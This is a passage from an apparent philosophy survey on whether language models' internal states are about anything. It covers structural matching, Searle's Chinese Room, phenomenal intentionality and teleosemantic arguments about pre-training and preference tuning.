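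Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives evidence that a rich structure can match relatively few others. Researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages using only their geometry, with no list of known translations, and extracted a bilingual dictionary. This probably wouldn't work if a great many other pairings fitted equally well.

A dictionary still connects words only to other words, as Harnad complained. Søgaard accepts a version of this limit. He distinguishes "weak" reference, to some representation of the world, from "strong" reference, to the world itself. He claims that evidence of this kind supports at least weak reference.

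Newman's method of defining relations in the world to match a given structure works however rich the structure is, because the relations it defines can be equally rich. Søgaard replies that a language model has a fixed measure of similarity between vectors, and that the relations must be interpretable, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. But fixing the measure settles only the relation between vectors, so Newman's method can still invent a matching relation in the world. Requiring interpretable relations excludes these inventions, but if "interpretable" means that people recognise the relation, people's interpretations help to fix the content. A better reply would be that age, distance and similarity of colour are real features of the world and Newman's relations are not. This reply needs neither interpreters nor causes, though a theorist would have to explain why content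 involves real features rather than invented ones.

Even that wouldn't be enough for language models. The ways people use "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" in text also form a real structure, which resembles the structure of the colours, so a model's activations could match both.

### Correspondences that a system uses

Williams argues that a correspondence between internal and external relations can help to give a state content only if the system exploits it. He takes his two conditions for exploitation largely from Shea. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the external one.

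The first condition excludes patterns that have no effect on the system's processing. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to match some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Williams takes a study by Merullo and colleagues as suggestive evidence that language models meet this condition. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and obtained "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. In some cases the intervention only moved the capital higher in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 37% of cases it did nothing.

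The second condition is that the match with the world must help explain the system's success. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but that match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. To apply this condition to a language model, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the next word.

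Williams identifies a model's task from its training. Pre-training rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true, but human raters can reward answers for being accurate. A model trained only to predict text might still use a map of the real world as a step towards its predictions, or it might equally use the statistics of place names directly. To find out which, Williams proposes changing the model's activations to match the real structure more closely, then changing them to match the text statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The two structures should differ in some cases, because text probably mentions Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

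Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for city names away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. But they didn't try the same intervention with text statistics, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict words. Williams therefore concludes that content about the world is possible for a text-only model, but that nobody has yet shown that a model has it. Søgaard is more confident, citing studies in which models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. That evidence doesn't distinguish content about the world from content about the text either, since better text statistics could produce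 the same improvement.

Exploitation answers Newman's objection better than richness does, but it depends on facts outside the system. An engineer can test the first condition by examining the network alone. The second depends on the environment and on a standard of success, which Williams takes from the system's history, as teleosemanticists do. Someone who defined success by the system's present needs could leave out the history but would still have to include the environment.

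### Fixing a few points

Another reply is to connect a few states to the world by causes and let the structure determine what the rest represent. If a network's colour states matched a three-dimensional colour space so well that the match preserved every distance, fixing which colours four of the states represent would fix all the others, as long as those four colours did not all lie in one plane. Real matches are only approximate and need more fixed points, but perhaps not many. Søgaard reports that a few dozen known translations, such as loan words or the numbers from 1 to 50, can be enough to line up two languages.

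To determine what all the internal states are about, we need both causal connections that fix some of them and a restriction to real external relations. If Newman's invented relations were allowed, fixing 4 of 20 colour states would still leave 16! (about 21 trillion) ways of pairing the other 16 with colours.

Putnam objected that "causes" is just another word, which we can reinterpret like any other. But the reply requires only that the causal connection exists, however anyone describes it. A more serious problem is that each fixed point needs its own content, so an external theory still has to choose between that point's near and far causes. A text-only model would have to get its fixed points through the people who wrote the text, perhaps by the kind of inheritance that Mandelkern and Linzen describe.

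### Meaning without word-to-world links

One can also reject the demand for a unique match. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, deny that words have the direct connections to things that externalists describe. They ask what "democracy", "love" or "here" could trace back to. They also imagine John and James hunting each other. John might chase James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. If both descriptions referred to a single event in the world, that event would have to be both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that words serve as instructions to a speaker's systems for thought and planning, and that people refer to things, rather than words doing so.

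Baggio and Murphy think that language models lack the mental structures that reference requires, although this approach might seem to favour machines with rich internal organisation. They allow that a model's text can be *about* electrons, because it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. Readers can therefore check whether the text is true, which Baggio and Murphy consider important. But the text's subject then depends on human language, so this doesn't give the model's internal states any original content.

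Their account of truth is also harder to accept than their examples. They say that Luke's claim about Peano is false according to our internal models of the world. But if everyone's internal model contained Luke's mistake, the incompleteness theorem would still be Gödel's, and it is unclear what would make Luke's claim false on their account.

### Combining roles and causes

Block accepts that internal roles don't determine reference. In his two-factor theory, meaning has an internal part, conceptual role, and an external part, which a causal theory of reference might explain. The internal part distinguishes "Superman flies" from "Clark Kent flies", and the external part distinguishes Block's thoughts about water from his double's. Fodor complained that roles lead only from words to more words, as if "Napoleon won at Waterloo" meant a set of instructions for finding that sentence in a library.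 Block replies that the external part connects the name to Napoleon.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore then asked what holds the two parts together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question. Language models suggest a partial answer, because the same texts that pass on a name also record what people infer when they use it. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) makes a similar division between a history of use, which may connect a model's words to things, and internal relations, which have to make that connection usable, for example by separating Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

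Søgaard reaches a combined view by comparing five positions on language models. He uses the term "inferential semantics" for the relations among expressions. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is part of it. The table follows his classification.

| Who holds the position | Do models have inferential semantics? | What gives them reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | No | Nothing |
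| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | Nothing |
| Søgaard in earlier work | Yes | Internal structure that matches the world |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Yes | Chains of human use |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | Human feedback, so only chatbots have it |
| Søgaard in 2025 | Yes | Both internal structure and external causes |

Søgaard argues that models must have inferential semantics because they are too small to memorise their training text and so have to generalise. He suggests that structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and that chains of use are the more natural explanation for proper names.

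One of Søgaard's arguments against relying on external causes alone is that training starts from random weights, which affect the finished network, so external causes don't fully determine it. This is true of the network's weights, but it doesn't follow that it is true of what the network's states are about, since two networks with different weights could have states about the same things. Søgaard notes that models with different starting weights often develop similar structures.

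His other argument is better. A model could train on billions of pages and learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. It would have the same causal links to human speakers as a successful model. A defender of chains of use could accept that any names it would output still refer, just as the names in a photocopy do. But no state inside the model could be about Paris, because nothing in the network would distinguish Paris from Rome.

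## Content from consciousness or the brain's own powers

People who think about Paris usually know that they are thinking about Paris without checking what caused the thought or how anyone used the name before them. A theory based on causes, selection or structure could assign the content "Paris" to a state of a network even if the state meant nothing to the network. Some philosophers think such a state would not really be about Paris. John Searle traces the aboutness of thought to causal powers of the brain, defenders of phenomenal intentionality trace it to conscious experience, and others trace it to the needs of living organisms.

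### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, receives one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could also answer questions about such unstated details. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

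Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that computer programs that answered questions about stories did not understand the stories. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that any of the symbols refer to the hamburgers in the story.

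The argument has three premises, which Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, states in a few lines:

- A program consists of formal operations, which identify symbols only by their shapes.
- Minds have contents.
- Formal operations are not enough by themselves to produce content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The first premise applies to language models as well as to Schank's programs. A model's program consists largely of multiplications and additions, and someone could do them by hand without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with language. For a model with 100 billion weights, each token takes roughly 200 billion operations. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Intuitions about such a man may be less trustworthy than those about someone with a rule book, but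 the argument has the same form.

Most people in this debate accept the second premise, though Dennett denies that the contents of minds are original. The example of the calculator that adds or multiplies depending on how people read its numerals gives some support to the third premise. Informational, causal-historical and teleosemantic theorists can accept that premise, since they think content depends on something besides formal operations. It therefore counts only against theories that explain content by internal organisation alone. Searle needs a further argument to show that a computer with the right connections to the world would also lack content.

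Some of Searle's critics reject even the third premise. They argue that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He would know that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but all he would know about the Chinese symbols is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

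Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that nothing in a person can be about hamburgers unless the person knows it. But vision scientists often describe states early in the visual system as representing edges, although nobody is aware of having those states. If they are right, the system the man has memorised might have states about hamburgers without his knowledge. Searle rejects such descriptions because he thinks aboutness depends on consciousness. His answer therefore relies on a claim that the Chinese Room doesn't establish.

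The computer scientist Robert Wilensky argued in 1980 that the example has little to do with aboutness in particular. If the man follows a program that simulates someone with anxiety that isn't about anything, it is just as hard to believe that he or the system feels anxious. Searle agreed that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety instead. This suggests that the example is appealing largely because experience seems to be absent, and a state without experience might still be about something.

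### What the brain is supposed to add

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts human beings as machines. He claims that anything with intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. In one version of his Chinese room thought experiment, the man in the room operates water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When he turns the right taps, Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but lack its power to produce intentional states. He allows that Martians with brains made of something else might have that power, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry from chlorophyll's.

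Haugeland tested the proposal by imagining a Chinese speaker whose neurons are coated so that they cannot fire. A demon stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese, because anything that reproduces the brain's causes at a low enough level will reproduce their effects. He also thought researchers could test whether silicon might replace damaged parts of a brain.

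These concessions make Searle's view less opposed to machine minds than it first appears, but they also show how little it predicts. We can't tell whether a chip has the right powers without knowing which of the brain's many powers matter, and Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down. But a simulation of someone doing addition does produce correct sums, and Searle's critics think aboutness is more like addition than fire.

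Searle holds that content, in at least one sense of the word, depends only on what happens in the brain. When he sees a tree, light from the tree starts a series of events in his brain that ends in a visual experience. The same events could occur without a tree, and he would then have a hallucination with the same content. Whether the tree is there affects only whether the experience is accurate. Searle calls the aboutness of mental states "intrinsic intentionality", by which he means both that it is independent of interpreters and that its content depends on the brain in this way.

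### A robot with a man inside

In the robot reply, a computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which gives the computer the connections to the world that Schank's programs lacked. The robot can move about, hammer nails and do something very much like seeing. Supporters of the reply say that this robot would have genuine understanding.

Searle notes that the robot reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. The camera only gives him more symbols, so he doesn't see what is in front of the robot, and he doesn't intend to move its legs.

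Fodor agreed with Searle that no program is enough for content, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things might be. He argued that a link running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind. Searle replied with a dilemma. Suppose that egg foo yung causes the symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room. If the man does not learn from this what the symbol means, the causal link has added nothing. If he does, the link has given him an additional awareness of what the symbol refers to, and this awareness supplies the content. Fodor admitted that he couldn't say which links were the right ones. Searle answered that they are whichever links produce content in the agent.

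External theories don't require anyone to know about the causal links, so the dilemma is less effective than it looks. Luke refers to Peano without knowing how the name reached him, and a frog knows nothing about its ancestors. Suppose a man inside Shea's machine does its subtractions by hand, with no idea what the numbers are for. If the position reading is too high, the machine still stops short of its power source. Shea's explanation of the failure, that the machine misrepresented its position, is as good as it was before, regardless of what the man understands.

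Searle could answer that nothing is mistaken in this case and the machine has merely stopped in the wrong place. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) likewise says that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. This may well be true of mistakes in the ordinary sense, which only a thinker can make, but it doesn't follow that a state must mean something to its owner to be about anything.

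Keshet also considers language models that process images or sound, and concludes that their aboutness is still derived. His evidence is that these models often rely too heavily on text and describe things the image doesn't show. But developers could reduce such errors, so this evidence supports a weaker claim than Searle's, which would apply even to a model that used its camera perfectly. Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, questions more generally whether giving a machine a body would be enough.

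### Whether computation needs an observer

In 1980, Searle assumed that there is a plain fact about which program a computer is running, but he later called this a mistake. A computer's circuits contain voltages, and engineers decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. If they are free to choose any assignment, almost anything can count as a computer. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He compared computers to chairs. An object may happen to be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only if somebody uses or regards it as one.

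The objection that computation itself depends on an observer differs from the Chinese Room, which grants that the man is following a program but denies that the program gives him any content. If computation depends on an observer, then describing a network's activations as numbers is already an interpretation. The states that are supposed to carry content would therefore depend on people even before anyone asked what those states were about.

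The main reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that a machine runs a program only if its states cause one another in the right way, including in cases that don't arise. An adding circuit that receives 1 and 1 gives the binary answer 10, and it would have given 01 if the second input had been 0. Someone might find events in a wall that match the first sum, but changing one of those events wouldn't produce the second answer. Searle accepts that a stricter definition along these lines can probably exclude the wall, but he thinks the deeper problem remains because an observer still has to assign the 0s and 1s.

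Searle is right that what a circuit computes depends on how we label its voltages. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage counts as 1, the circuit computes "and". If high voltage counts as 0, it computes "or". But the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way under both labellings, whether or not anyone is watching. Theories of content based on causes or selection need only this physical dependence. A pattern of voltages can vary with dogs, affect later states, and survive training because of this, whether or not anyone counts the pattern as a number.

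### Aboutness as part of experience

Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a state, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. The theory of phenomenal intentionality holds that some states are about things just because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other states that are about something get their content at least partly from these. On this view, having the experience of seeing a red cube is enough to represent a red cube, without an interpreter or a history.

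The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes several versions of the view that content comes from consciousness. Angela Mendelovici holds that every genuinely intentional state has its content because of experience. Brian Loar, Uriah Kriegel, Terence Horgan and John Tienson also accept states whose content derives from experience less directly. One motive for all these views is that other theories don't seem to explain why a state that tracks rabbits should enable its owner to think about rabbits.

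Another argument appeals to how definite thoughts are. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts. A Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth might therefore be unable to tell whether people were thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. Yet people clearly think about rabbits. Horgan and his colleagues conclude that experience determines which of the two a person is thinking about, because thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about their parts.

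Kripke's example of "quus" raises the same problem for arithmetic. Quus works like plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If developers train a network only on sums of numbers below 57, its training fits both plus and quus. They can test it on 68 + 57, but no finite series of tests covers every number. The tests also don't show whether an unexpected answer is a mistake about addition or the right answer for some other function.

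Experience can explain such differences only if thoughts have a distinctive feel beyond any words or images that accompany them. Horgan and Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They think that understanding it each way feels different, even though the words are the same. Robert Wilson tried a similar experiment, first thinking that George Bush was president while images of a speech ran through his mind. He later had the same thought with no such images and no experience that seemed to be about Bush. Introspection hasn't resolved this disagreement.

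Adam Pautz objects that the argument assumes that the physical facts leave content undecided even though content is definite. Anyone who thinks that consciousness is physical will reject this combination. Experience also seems unlikely to solve the arithmetical case, because the experience of adding 2 and 3 doesn't obviously include the answer to 68 + 57.

### Brains in vats and the colour red

Suppose an exact duplicate of a woman's brain floats in a vat, and a computer sends it the same signals that her brain receives from her body. When she believes she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, the duplicate seems to believe the same thing, although its belief is false. The computer caused the duplicate's belief, and no beach was involved. If the two beliefs have the same content, their different causes can't explain that content.

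Horgan and Tienson make a similar argument about any two beings whose experiences have always been alike. The two would share many perceptual contents, so they would form the same beliefs about what they seemed to perceive. These beliefs, together with the experience of thinking, would lead them to share many beliefs about other matters.

The vat example supports the idea that something internal determines content. But the duplicate shares the woman's internal organisation as well as her experience, so a theorist who appealed only to inferential roles could give the same verdict. Loar therefore has to argue separately that causal relations among brain states can't explain content without experience. Wilson doubts that the example is neutral evidence, since people's reactions may depend on the theory they already hold. In the same book as his machine without sense organs, Putnam argued that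 a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think about vats, because it would have no suitable causal connection to them.

Loar thinks that experience makes a thought purport to refer to something, while external relations determine what it actually refers to. On this view, the duplicate has the woman's perspective on a beach but doesn't refer to any beach she has visited.

Mendelovici and Pautz draw a different kind of argument from colour. On tracking theories, states represent what they track, so an experience of red represents some physical property of surfaces, such as a disposition to reflect light of certain wavelengths. They object that red looks like a simple quality spread over the surface of a tomato, not like a physical property of this kind. They conclude that tracking theories assign the wrong content, and that a theory based on experience can assign the right one.

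One problem with this conclusion is that no such simple quality appears in physics. If tomatoes don't have it, experiences of their colour are never accurate. A tracking theorist can also reply that a state may represent a property without revealing what that property is. People thought about water long before they knew that it was H₂O, and an experience might likewise represent a way of reflecting light without presenting it as one. This reply seems plausible as an account of what the experience refers to, but less convincing as an account of how red appears to the viewer.

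### Unconscious thoughts and particular things

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. Someone who was thinking about something else five minutes ago still believed that monkeys like bananas, and it is hard to see what experience could have given that belief its content. Cognitive scientists also attribute content to states that never become conscious, including some that guide a person's hand towards a cup.

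Searle responds that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to produce a conscious one. This works fairly well for the belief about monkeys, but less well for someone who sincerely thinks that men and women are equal yet consistently treats women as inferior. We would naturally attribute an unconscious sexist belief to this person, even though they tend to have the opposite conscious thoughts. Mendelovici denies that ordinary background beliefs are genuinely intentional, and says that scientists can usefully treat unconscious states as if they had content. That saves the theory, but only by denying that much of what psychology describes is about anything.

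Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would attribute that content to it. The content comes from the interpreter's own conscious thoughts. If this applied to artificial systems, an unconscious network's activations could be about Paris, but only in a derived sense.

Reference to particular things raises a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of Twin Earth in which Alice and Twin Alice have had exactly the same experiences, and each has a brother called Bob. Each woman's thought "Bob is happy" is true only if her own brother is happy, so their shared experiences don't determine which Bob each is thinking about.

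Katalin Farkas and others reply that the two women's thoughts have the same content, and that their surroundings determine which brother makes each thought true. Horgan, Tienson and Loar give each thought two contents. One comes from experience and is roughly about a person with certain Bob-like features, while the other also depends on the environment and is about the actual brother. Both replies appeal to something outside the thinker to explain why Alice's thought depends on this Bob, so external causes are still part of the explanation even if consciousness is necessary for original content.

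### Whether a conscious machine's words would mean anything

If phenomenal intentionality is the source of all aboutness, a machine without experience has no original content, however it is trained and whatever sensors it has. The theory covers only actual intentional states, so its defenders can allow that some merely possible being has aboutness without consciousness, but an existing unconscious network with original content would be a counterexample. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) claims that language models are such systems because they respond to the structure of meanings and so have genuine semantic intelligence without experience. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would accept that the models respond to this structure but deny that this amounts to aboutness.

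Consciousness might not be enough either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, describes a person who deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. This person is conscious, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious language model could be in the same position. Its words would have original meaning only if it had states, such as beliefs, that were correct or incorrect for the model itself.

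The example shows that being conscious while producing a symbol doesn't give the symbol a meaning. But it doesn't refute phenomenal intentionality, because the copier's visual experience is still about the shapes on the page. The example also suggests that a language model might produce sentences about Paris while having experiences about something unrelated.

### Organisms that have something at stake

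A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is food for it only because of how it keeps itself alive. Some philosophers think that aboutness begins with living things for which events can go well or badly. Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, a language model's states lack original content because nothing is at stake for the model. It doesn't have to find food or repair itself, and its weights stay the same whether or not what it writes about Paris is true.

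Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defended a related but more radical view in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. They argue that information in Dretske's sense is only covariation, which cannot give a state conditions under which it is true or accurate. They call this difficulty the hard problem of content. They accept that evolution has directed a frog's response at flies, but they deny that the frog's state represents flies in a way that could be true or false. In their view, content arises only with shared social practices, especially language.

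Marcin Miłkowski replied in 2015 that philosophers had solved the problem long before. Dretske and Millikan never relied on covariation alone; they added functions to explain how a state can be wrong. Miłkowski also accused Hutto and Myin of a double standard. If functions and causes can't produce content in a frog, he argues, it is unclear how they could in people who talk to one another, so Hutto and Myin would have to accept content in both cases or in neither.

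The first part of the reply is correct about Dretske and Millikan, but Hutto and Myin can say that a function explains only failure, since a heart that doesn't pump has failed without anything about it being false. Shea's machine gives a better reason to speak of content. When its position reading is 3 too high, it stops 3 metres short, and when the reading is 2 too low, it goes 2 metres too far. The size and direction of each failure match the error in the reading. A failing heart has no state that matches its failure in this way, so "misrepresentation" explains something about the machine that "malfunction" doesn't.

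Hutto and Myin's view has less clear consequences for language models than the view based on biological needs. On their view, correlations between activations and the world would not be enough for content, but a model might acquire content by taking part in human linguistic practices. Hutto and Myin would then have to say what taking part requires. Mandelkern and Linzen face much the same difficulty when they ask whether a model can belong to a community of speakers.

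Biological needs also explain some contents better than others. They help to explain why a bacterium's states might be about sugar, but people think about the Andromeda galaxy and large prime numbers, which make no difference to their survival. Although being alive may explain why anything matters to a person, a defender of biological needs would also have to appeal to causes, language or internal organisation to explain why a thought is about Andromeda and not some other galaxy.

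## What training selects a network's states to track: text, human beliefs or the world

Teleosemantics allows a system's state to be about something even if the system has no consciousness or biological needs, as long as selection or learning kept the state because it tracked that thing. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether training keeps a language model's states because they track patterns in text, what people believe, or the things people write about.

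### Whether gradient descent is selection

Natural selection works on a population. Frogs vary, some catch more flies than others, and the successful ones leave more offspring. Pre-training usually involves a single network, which has no rivals and no offspring. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

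new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where w is a weight, L is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a unit near the end of a network has an activation of 1 when a text concerns rain and 0 when it doesn't, and a weight w connects it to the token "umbrella". The model gives "umbrella" a probability p of being the next token. When the unit is active, training with the usual measure of error raises w by η(1 − p) if the next token is "umbrella" and lowers it by ηp if it isn't, where η is the learning rate. If p is 0.2 and η is 0.1, w rises by 0.08 or falls by 0.02, so the changes balance when "umbrella" follows one time in five. When the unit is inactive, w stays the same.

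This resembles selection because the connection's past effects explain its present strength. It differs because the algorithm calculates what a small change in w would have done, without trying higher and lower values against each other, whereas natural selection acted on the blood our ancestors' hearts actually pumped. Some kinds of post-training are closer to natural selection because the model actually generates several answers to one question, and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more probable.

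Coelho Mollo and Millière call training a form of selection through learning, and add that engineers also select when they choose between designs. Shea's theory also accepts learning as a source of functions and doesn't require a population. This seems reasonable, because teleosemantics requires a state's past effects to explain why the state is there, and in a network trained by gradient descent they can. Like evolution, gradient descent also leaves by-products, which have no function.

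The umbrella example also shows why the dispute is difficult, because the calculation depends on whether the word "umbrella" came next, not on whether it rained.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something in the world only if it has a causal link to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing. They think text written by people easily provides the causal link, so most of their argument concerns the function.

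They accept that a language model's "proximate" function is to predict tokens, and that success at this depends only on text. But by predicting tokens, a model may also perform an "ultimate" function, such as describing the world accurately. Their clearest case is preference tuning, a kind of post-training in which people compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

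A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. If a judge prefers answer a to answer b, it adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here π(a) is the probability the model now gives to a, π₀(a) is the probability before tuning, β controls how far the model may move from π₀, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The quantity falls as a becomes more probable and b less probable, relative to their values before tuning.

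Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" or "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the judges prefer "Canberra". An activation that carries information about which city is the capital makes the preferred answer more probable, so training strengthens that activation. They hold that the activation acquires the function of tracking the capital in this way, and that it misrepresents if it later leads the model to name Sydney.

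A model that often makes things up can still have states with the function of tracking facts, just as a frog that often misses flies can still have a fly detector. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to subjects on which judges rewarded accuracy. They think helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since whether a recipe helps someone depends on how the food turns out.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model learns to predict tokens throughout training, even when people judge its answers, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about correlations between tokens. This describes what the model does at each step, but doesn't explain why training favoured one way of doing it. By the same reasoning, a frog's visual system could only be about nerve impulses, because it only turns some impulses into others.

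### Whether fine-tuning is too small a change

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning (his term for post-training), a "relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a model's states have content. Language models were already impressive without it. Before anyone had fine-tuned GPT-3 (2020), people could use it as a chatbot, and it broke records held by earlier, fine-tuned models on language tests. Grindrod thinks we ask whether models have meaningful states only because they perform so well, so the answer shouldn't depend on a procedure that contributes little to that performance.

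Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive results without having any. Preference tuning may improve a model only slightly and still introduce a new standard of correctness.

The reply answers Grindrod's objection as he states it, but a harder version concerns individual states. Suppose pre-training produced an activation pattern for Canberra and all its connections to later layers, and post-training changed those connections only slightly. According to teleosemantics, post-training could still give the pattern a new function, because selection can do this by keeping an old trait for a new reason, as with penguins' flippers. But post-training must have kept the pattern because of its effects on the answers. If no judge ever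 saw an answer about Australia, the pattern may have survived without being selected again, and its only function would be the one it got from pre-training.

Models' abilities also depend increasingly on fine-tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 commentary.

### The argument from pre-training

Training on text alone might also select for states that track the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rightly reject the argument that a system trained to predict the next word can't represent the world. Evolution favours whatever helps animals reproduce, and it gave frogs states that track flies because tracking flies helps frogs reproduce. Likewise, a training target determines what counts as success, but not how a network achieves it.

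Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why tracking the world might help with prediction. There are far more ways of describing a situation than situations. Suppose English has 50 ways of saying that it is raining, and rain makes 40 continuations more likely, including "umbrella" and "puddle". A network that learned every link separately would need 50 × 40 = 2,000 connections. If it instead had one intermediate state that any of the 50 wordings activates and that makes all 40 continuations more likely, it would need only 50 + 40 = 90. The network has a limited number of weights, so training favours the intermediate state.

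They connect this to the mathematical result that reducing the error in predicting tokens is equivalent to compressing the text more efficiently. When something with a definite structure generates the text, the most efficient compression follows that structure. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which developed states that track the pieces on the board.

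Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains. A game has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and most text does not. The rain example suggests another reason for caution, because the intermediate state would be just as useful for predicting the words of a novel in which it rains, or of a weather report that is wrong. "Umbrella" becomes more likely in all these texts, whether or not any rain fell. When the text doesn't match the weather, a state that tracks the text is more useful for prediction than one that tracks the weather. This mismatch can't arise in Othello, because the list of moves determines where the pieces are.

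The state might therefore be about what the text describes, which is rain, and not just about which words occur together. But a theory would still have to explain how the content comes to involve rain, and true weather reports are only part of the model's training data.

Grindrod, like Patrick Butlin in 2021, thinks that prediction concerns only relations between words. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict its texts and write convincing new ones. So a model can succeed at prediction without tracking anything that words refer to, but this doesn't show that a model trained on English succeeds that way, because the patterns in English texts depend partly on how the world is. Similarly, even if frogs could have lived on seeds, their fly detectors would still have evolved by catching flies.

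Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider learning within a single prompt. A user might list some colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". In some experiments, networks trained to predict sequences learned to carry out something like gradient descent internally while processing such examples. The activations that fit the examples might then acquire a short-lived function of tracking colours, although the weights don't change. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, considers this case even more clearly confined to language than training is. It is at least the weakest of Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposals, because the activations disappear after the reply and no process preserves them for having succeeded.

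### Vectors that track the company words keep

The case that training selects a network's states to track text is strongest for Word2Vec, an older and simpler method from 2013. It trains a small network to predict missing words from their neighbours. Developers then keep the network's weights as word embeddings, one vector for each word. The offset from "man" to "woman" in these vectors is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen".

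Grindrod reports a finding that one version of Word2Vec implicitly encodes a table of how strongly words are associated. The association between a word w and a neighbouring word c is

log₂[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))].

Suppose that "dog" makes up one in 1,000 words and "bark" one in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, the pair would make up one in 2,000,000 pairs of neighbouring words. If it actually makes up one in 200,000, the words occur together ten times as often as expected by chance, and their association is about 3.3.

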